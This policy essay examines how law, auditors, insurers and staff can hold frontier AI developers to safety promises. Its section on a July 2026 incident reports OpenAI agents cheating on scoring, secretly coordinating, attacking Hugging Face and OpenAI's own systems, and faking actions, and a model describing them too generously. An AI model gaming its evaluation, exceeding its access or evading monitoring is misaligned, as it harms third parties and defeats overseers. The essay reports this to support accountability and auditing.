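If two competing developers agreed to delay a release, they might break the law. American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and two companies that jointly hold back a better product leave customers with a worse one. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court said that argument should be made to Congress.

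Antitrust enforcers have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. An agreement to slow AI could also protect whichever company is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the race is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is winning it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

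Courts are more tolerant of shared safety standards and testing methods. Even so, Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers who exchange safety information may face legal trouble, and suggests passing it through a government or private intermediary. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Pachocki's plan may avoid the problem because each developer would decide for itself, although a court might treat a public invitation followed by identical promises as evidence of an agreement. Developers can safely ask Congress together for a law that slows them all, because American courts protect joint lobbying even when it would reduce competition.

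The law treats groups of outsiders differently:

- Consumers who boycott a company for political reasons have strong protection under a 1982 Supreme Court ruling, so a campaign like QuitGPT runs little risk.
- Unions are largely exempt when they bargain over pay and conditions.
- Business customers may often buy jointly, and a shared list of safety terms is easier to defend than a fixed price. If they also agree to boycott any developer that rejects the list, a court may object.
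- Insurers have a partial exemption, but it doesn't cover boycotts. They would take a serious legal risk if they all refused to insure Anthropic until it accepted outside evaluators.

Competition law therefore places the tightest limits on some of the private alliances that would have the most power over developers. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but private pressure would then depend on that law to work.

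### What the law now requires

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, but the Act's duties apply whether or not it signs the code.

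The federal government has relied on promises. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed the White House accord in September. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

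| Rule | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new frontier models, report serious incidents (usually within 15 days) | $1 million per violation |
| New York's law | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Assess and reduce the gravest risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents; under the code, usually admit outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
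| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and oversight by the board | None |

None of these rules requires developers to stop at a particular level of capability. California holds each developer to a framework that the developer writes itself, so a framework that allows weaker safeguards when a competitor has them could be legal. California's $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The European fine is more serious. At 3% of annual revenue, it could be about $2 billion for Anthropic at that quarter's rate, and Google's parent company, with revenue of over $400 billion, could owe $12 billion.

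California's law may also miss important models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Europe's strictest duties apply at a threshold ten times lower.

Congress could replace the state laws with a weaker national one. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The California Attorney General opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it in July. That December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress was still debating the question a year later. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wants it to limit how far AI can take over its own development. Such a limit would come much closer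 to the halt that no private group has won.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to restrain OpenAI through the courts. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in late September he demanded evidence from the company, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the monitoring needed to protect the public.

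*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes California Attorney General Bonta's two main arguments, that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the community at large, and that its safety promises deceived people. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and says it was one of 80 known incidents (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

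Both arguments use legal ideas much older than frontier AI, perhaps because the new state law defines a serious incident narrowly. Under that law, losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Florida had already sued OpenAI under similar general laws in June, blaming the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

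OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. If so, the suit resembles a penalty on A alone and could hold OpenAI back while others continue. But a ruling that careless testing is a public nuisance would warn every developer operating in California. The deception argument could do some harm, because a developer that promises nothing about safety can't be accused of breaking its word. That is a good reason for the law to require certain promises instead of just punishing false ones.

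### Laws that strengthen private groups

Law is often slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until 2026. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. Governments also have their own interests, as the Pentagon showed when it punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use.

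Private pressure can speed up legislation. Congress could act quickly on car safety in 1966 partly because federal buyers had already written a list of standards. California built its law around safety frameworks that the leading developers were already publishing. Legislators would have had to start from scratch if nobody had persuaded the developers to write those frameworks.

Many laws also give private groups more power. A right to union recognition helps staff bargain, and compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect developers. California's law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The law gives less protection to an engineer with no safety duties, and it doesn't protect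 conversations with independent safety organisations. That gap matters because the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said that staff no longer knew whether they could have such conversations.

Ball, a policy researcher, wants to offer AI developers protection from some lawsuits if they accept private regulation. Under his plan, a government commission would license several private regulators, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each regulator would set safety and security standards and audit its members every year. In return, nobody could sue a member for harm caused by people who misused its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He compares AI to electricity and telephones, whose suppliers aren't normally liable for their customers' crimes.

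A developer might choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and all its members would then lose their protection from lawsuits. This gives each member a reason to avoid a regulator that tolerates careless developers. But if all three leading developers joined the same regulator, the commission might hesitate to expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

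Because joining is voluntary, the standards can't cost a developer much more than the lawsuits it would avoid by joining. A developer that expects misuse claims to cost it $200 million a year might accept standards that cost $150 million, but not a delay that costs billions. Insurers could also have less reason to demand safeguards against misuse, because they would no longer have to pay for most of it. Unlike Ball, Amodei says that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from liability. Ball's plan would not have protected OpenAI from liability over the Hugging Face attack, though. More than a year before that attack, he wrote that OpenAI should probably be liable if a model escaped during testing and defrauded strangers.

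### What would settle the dispute

Anthropic's delay in November is a good test of the claim that no developer will hold back alone. If OpenAI and Google release stronger models and Anthropic still waits until its safeguards are ready, people who make that claim will have underestimated what a single company can do. If customers, staff or investors made Anthropic wait, they would also have to concede that pressure other than law can bind a developer. If Anthropic resumes as soon as it falls behind, they will have been right that developers don't keep the most important promise, which is to hold back even when competitors are ahead.

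Pachocki's common limits would test whether developers can restrain each other without a law. The test will come when a developer reaches a limit before it can monitor its models properly, with a competitor close behind.

The claim that law would do better also needs evidence, because developers had already published frameworks and tested their models before any law required them to. The best evidence would be a developer delaying a profitable model everywhere for fear of a European fine.

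## Whether outsiders can tell if a promise is kept

A customer, union or insurer can punish a developer for breaking a promise only if it finds out. In the earlier example, a hundred customers won a promise of tests that would cost the developer $30 million a year. The developer could save that money by secretly skipping the tests. If discovery would cost it $50 million, cheating saves money on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 60%. If the chance is only 20%, the customers need to threaten a loss of more than $150 million to deter cheating.

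Optimists think evaluators, auditors and staff can make it likely enough that a broken promise will be discovered. Sceptics reply that the developer decides what most of these people see. Both can point to 2026, when developers gave outsiders unusually deep access but kept the right to remove parts of what the outsiders wrote.

### Which promises are easiest to check

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Outsiders will easily find out whether each company has hired one. They may wait much longer to learn whether the auditor found anything wrong, because the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits.

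Most safety commitments similarly have a part that is easy to check and a part that is hard to check. The table lists the seven commitments roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Commitment | What outsiders can see | What a developer could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Access for external evaluators | Whether the evaluators got in | What it did not show them |
| Protection for staff who speak out | The contracts, if employees share them | Its real reason for dismissing somebody |
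| Testing before release | The published results | Weak tests and missing results |
| Incident reporting | The reports, and attacks that victims notice | Incidents inside its own systems |
| Delaying or halting development | Whether new models go on sale | Training and internal use |
| Limits on use | The published terms | Exceptions for particular customers |
| Security of model weights | Very little | Weak security, and perhaps a theft |

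Test reports are hard to judge, even when anyone can download them. If a developer writes that its model gave amateurs no significant help with making a virus, a reader would need to know how long the testers tried, how skilled they were and whether they had turned off the model's safeguards. An evaluator with access to the model could also repeat the test, which a customer with only the report could not do.

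Work on unreleased models is harder still to check. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July attack mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A promise to test every model before release would not have covered that prototype. This supports the argument by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, that auditors should examine whole companies instead of one model at a time (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Scaling Laws* podcast).

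### The record on earlier promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including to test their models and protect the model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these commitments, using a detailed rubric, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, but the average was 54% (52% in an earlier version of the paper). The companies averaged 17% on the security of model weights.

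The researchers could score only what companies had made public. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored badly, and one that described security it didn't have could have scored well. The 17% therefore suggests that outsiders had almost no way to tell how secure companies were, but it doesn't prove that most companies neglected security.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to publish policies on how they would assess risks and when they would act on them. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* noted soon afterwards that no binding American rule made companies follow through. Anyone can check whether a company has published such a policy, but checking whether the company follows it requires comparing its decisions with its internal evidence.

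METR recently reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, using a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished information from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Few customers could have reached that conclusion from the public report.

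### Who checks developers now

Britain's AI Security Institute needs developers' consent to test their models, but it doesn't depend on their money because taxpayers fund it. In 2024 it and its American counterpart published test results for models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

METR doesn't take payment from developers for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. In February and March 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited written reasoning. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make such an operation hard to shut down.

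The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, but they could redact their own confidential information. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR needed good relations with the companies, so it objected to relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and of little relevance.

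Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company went further in October by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that it is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require some redactions. The November report on the speed of Anthropic's research was heavily redacted. METR was free to tell readers this, but readers had to trust METR's judgement of the evidence they couldn't see.

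The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage co-founded, works on how auditors should do this job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI accepts free use of frontier developers' models but no money from the developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It has raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI companies' employees, The Decoder reports.

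| Who checks | Access | Who pays | What it may publish | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Models that developers share | Taxpayers | Some test results | Yes |
| METR's pilot at four developers | Internal models and private information | Not the developers, apart from free model use | Its own report, minus confidential details | Yes, and at first in secret |
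| METR inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | The same | Its conclusions, with redactions | Probably, but not quietly |
| AVERI | Mostly public information | Donors | Whatever it likes | It has little access to lose |

Developers choose their own evaluators, so a developer that dislikes one evaluator's conclusions can invite a more agreeable one next time. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators.

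People would still argue over the choice of evaluators if the government made it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI destroying humanity. A White House that distrusts the movement might pick evaluators who know less about these dangers.

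### What METR learned about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen warning signs weeks before the attack.

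OpenAI then let in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

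To check whether the records were complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. From this they concluded that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the messages. They also showed that more than 90% of the agents already using the message board had quickly joined the attack, and that about 7% of the records contained actions that agents had faked.

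The investigators had agreed to answer only seven questions, about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether its planned repairs would work, whether similar incidents had happened before, or how agents went on to break into more of OpenAI's own systems. An insurer deciding whether to cover OpenAI would probably care more about those questions than about the seven the investigators answered.

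They also could not run the prototype behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. There was far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. It made mistakes, sometimes described the agents' behaviour too generously, and could have misled them without their noticing.

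OpenAI could remove any unpublished information except the general terms of the investigation. The investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. But they admitted that they made some decisions about the text partly out of fear of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued against calling such an investigation independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time. This is a fair objection to an arrangement that depends on OpenAI's consent, though it seems too harsh on the findings, which embarrassed OpenAI and rested on a large amount of evidence. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American air accidents whether or not the airline agrees. American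 law also keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines less reason to resist.

### What customers, insurers and staff could add

Customers could write audit rights into their contracts. The clothing brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord made factories admit engineers the factories had not chosen. AI customers' contracts could name an auditor, let the auditor choose its own questions, and set a financial penalty if the developer refuses to answer. If a hundred banks shared one auditor, each would pay little and the developer would face only one audit. The auditor could show its full findings to a few of the banks' security specialists and give the others a summary.

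Insurers could refuse to cover a developer until their engineers had examined it, as nuclear insurers' engineers examine power stations. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* reports that AVERI expects insurers to be an important source of demand for audits, and that its donors include the company that employs Trout. But an insurer that finds a fault has no obvious reason to tell the public, and can raise the premium while keeping the reason confidential.

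Staff can often see a breach without any special access. Suppose each person who knows about a skipped test has a 2% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, well above the 60% needed in the earlier example. If only three people know, it is about 6%. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 20%, the chance of a report from a group of three would rise to about 49%. Staff can also make evaluators' visits more useful by telling them where to look.

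Cloud companies could help check whether a developer has halted training, since they can see how heavily it is using their chips. They would find it harder to tell whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. If developers can make better models with less computing power, as Kaplan's account of the 2026 Claude models suggests, evidence from chip use will become less useful.

Governments can force a company to produce documents, and some now have laws to build on. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, compares future AI auditors to accounting firms. One uncomfortable similarity is that companies normally choose and pay their accountants too.

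### Trade secrets, security and paperwork

Developers fear that evaluators will carry their methods to competitors. Reuters reports that the companies discussed barring anyone placed inside one developer from working at another at the same time. That rule seems reasonable. They also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, which could frighten staff who want to tell an evaluator something in private.

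The same fact can be both a trade secret and a sign of danger. For example, a new training method that competitors would like to know about might also make a model more deceptive, which the public has reason to know. A developer that can redact its own report has an incentive to call too much of it secret. An independent referee could read both the full and redacted reports and decide which cuts were justified, and the evaluator could give the full report to a public authority.

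Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole a key to its account for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May other attackers searched its systems for weaknesses. A fault had left some data from private models exposed, although METR found no evidence that anyone had taken it. METR has since hired a head of security. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises and equipment are less likely to leak secrets, but the developer can more easily watch what they do.

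Audits can turn into form-filling, as they did at Rana Plaza, where auditors had visited before the building collapsed. A certificate can also reveal little, as METR's experience shows. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers whether an organisation's security controls are well designed on a given date. The thief in March got in because one researcher had put the key on a badly protected personal server, and an auditor reading the security policy would probably not have discovered that.

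Audit checklists are especially likely to go out of date in AI. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor might repeat last year's test on a model that has learned to recognise it. A checklist is good enough for some promises, such as reporting a break-in within three days, but to judge the quality of tests, auditors need the freedom to ask unexpected questions.

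### How to test the inspectors

A government could test how well evaluators detect breaches by planting some. With a developer's consent, it might secretly falsify some test records, give an employee forbidden access to a copy of the weights, and start a training run that breaks the company's own rules. Customers would have some reason to rely on evaluators who found 16 of 20 planted breaches, but a clean report from evaluators who found only three would mean very little. Real breaches might be harder to find, because a developer would hide them more carefully.

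California's lawsuit could provide another test if it makes OpenAI's internal documents public, because outsiders could then compare them with what the company and its evaluators published. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if the documents revealed a serious breach that evaluators had missed, or had found but been unable to mention. It would be weaker if an auditor hired under the White House accord reported that its client had broken a promise and the auditor still kept its access.
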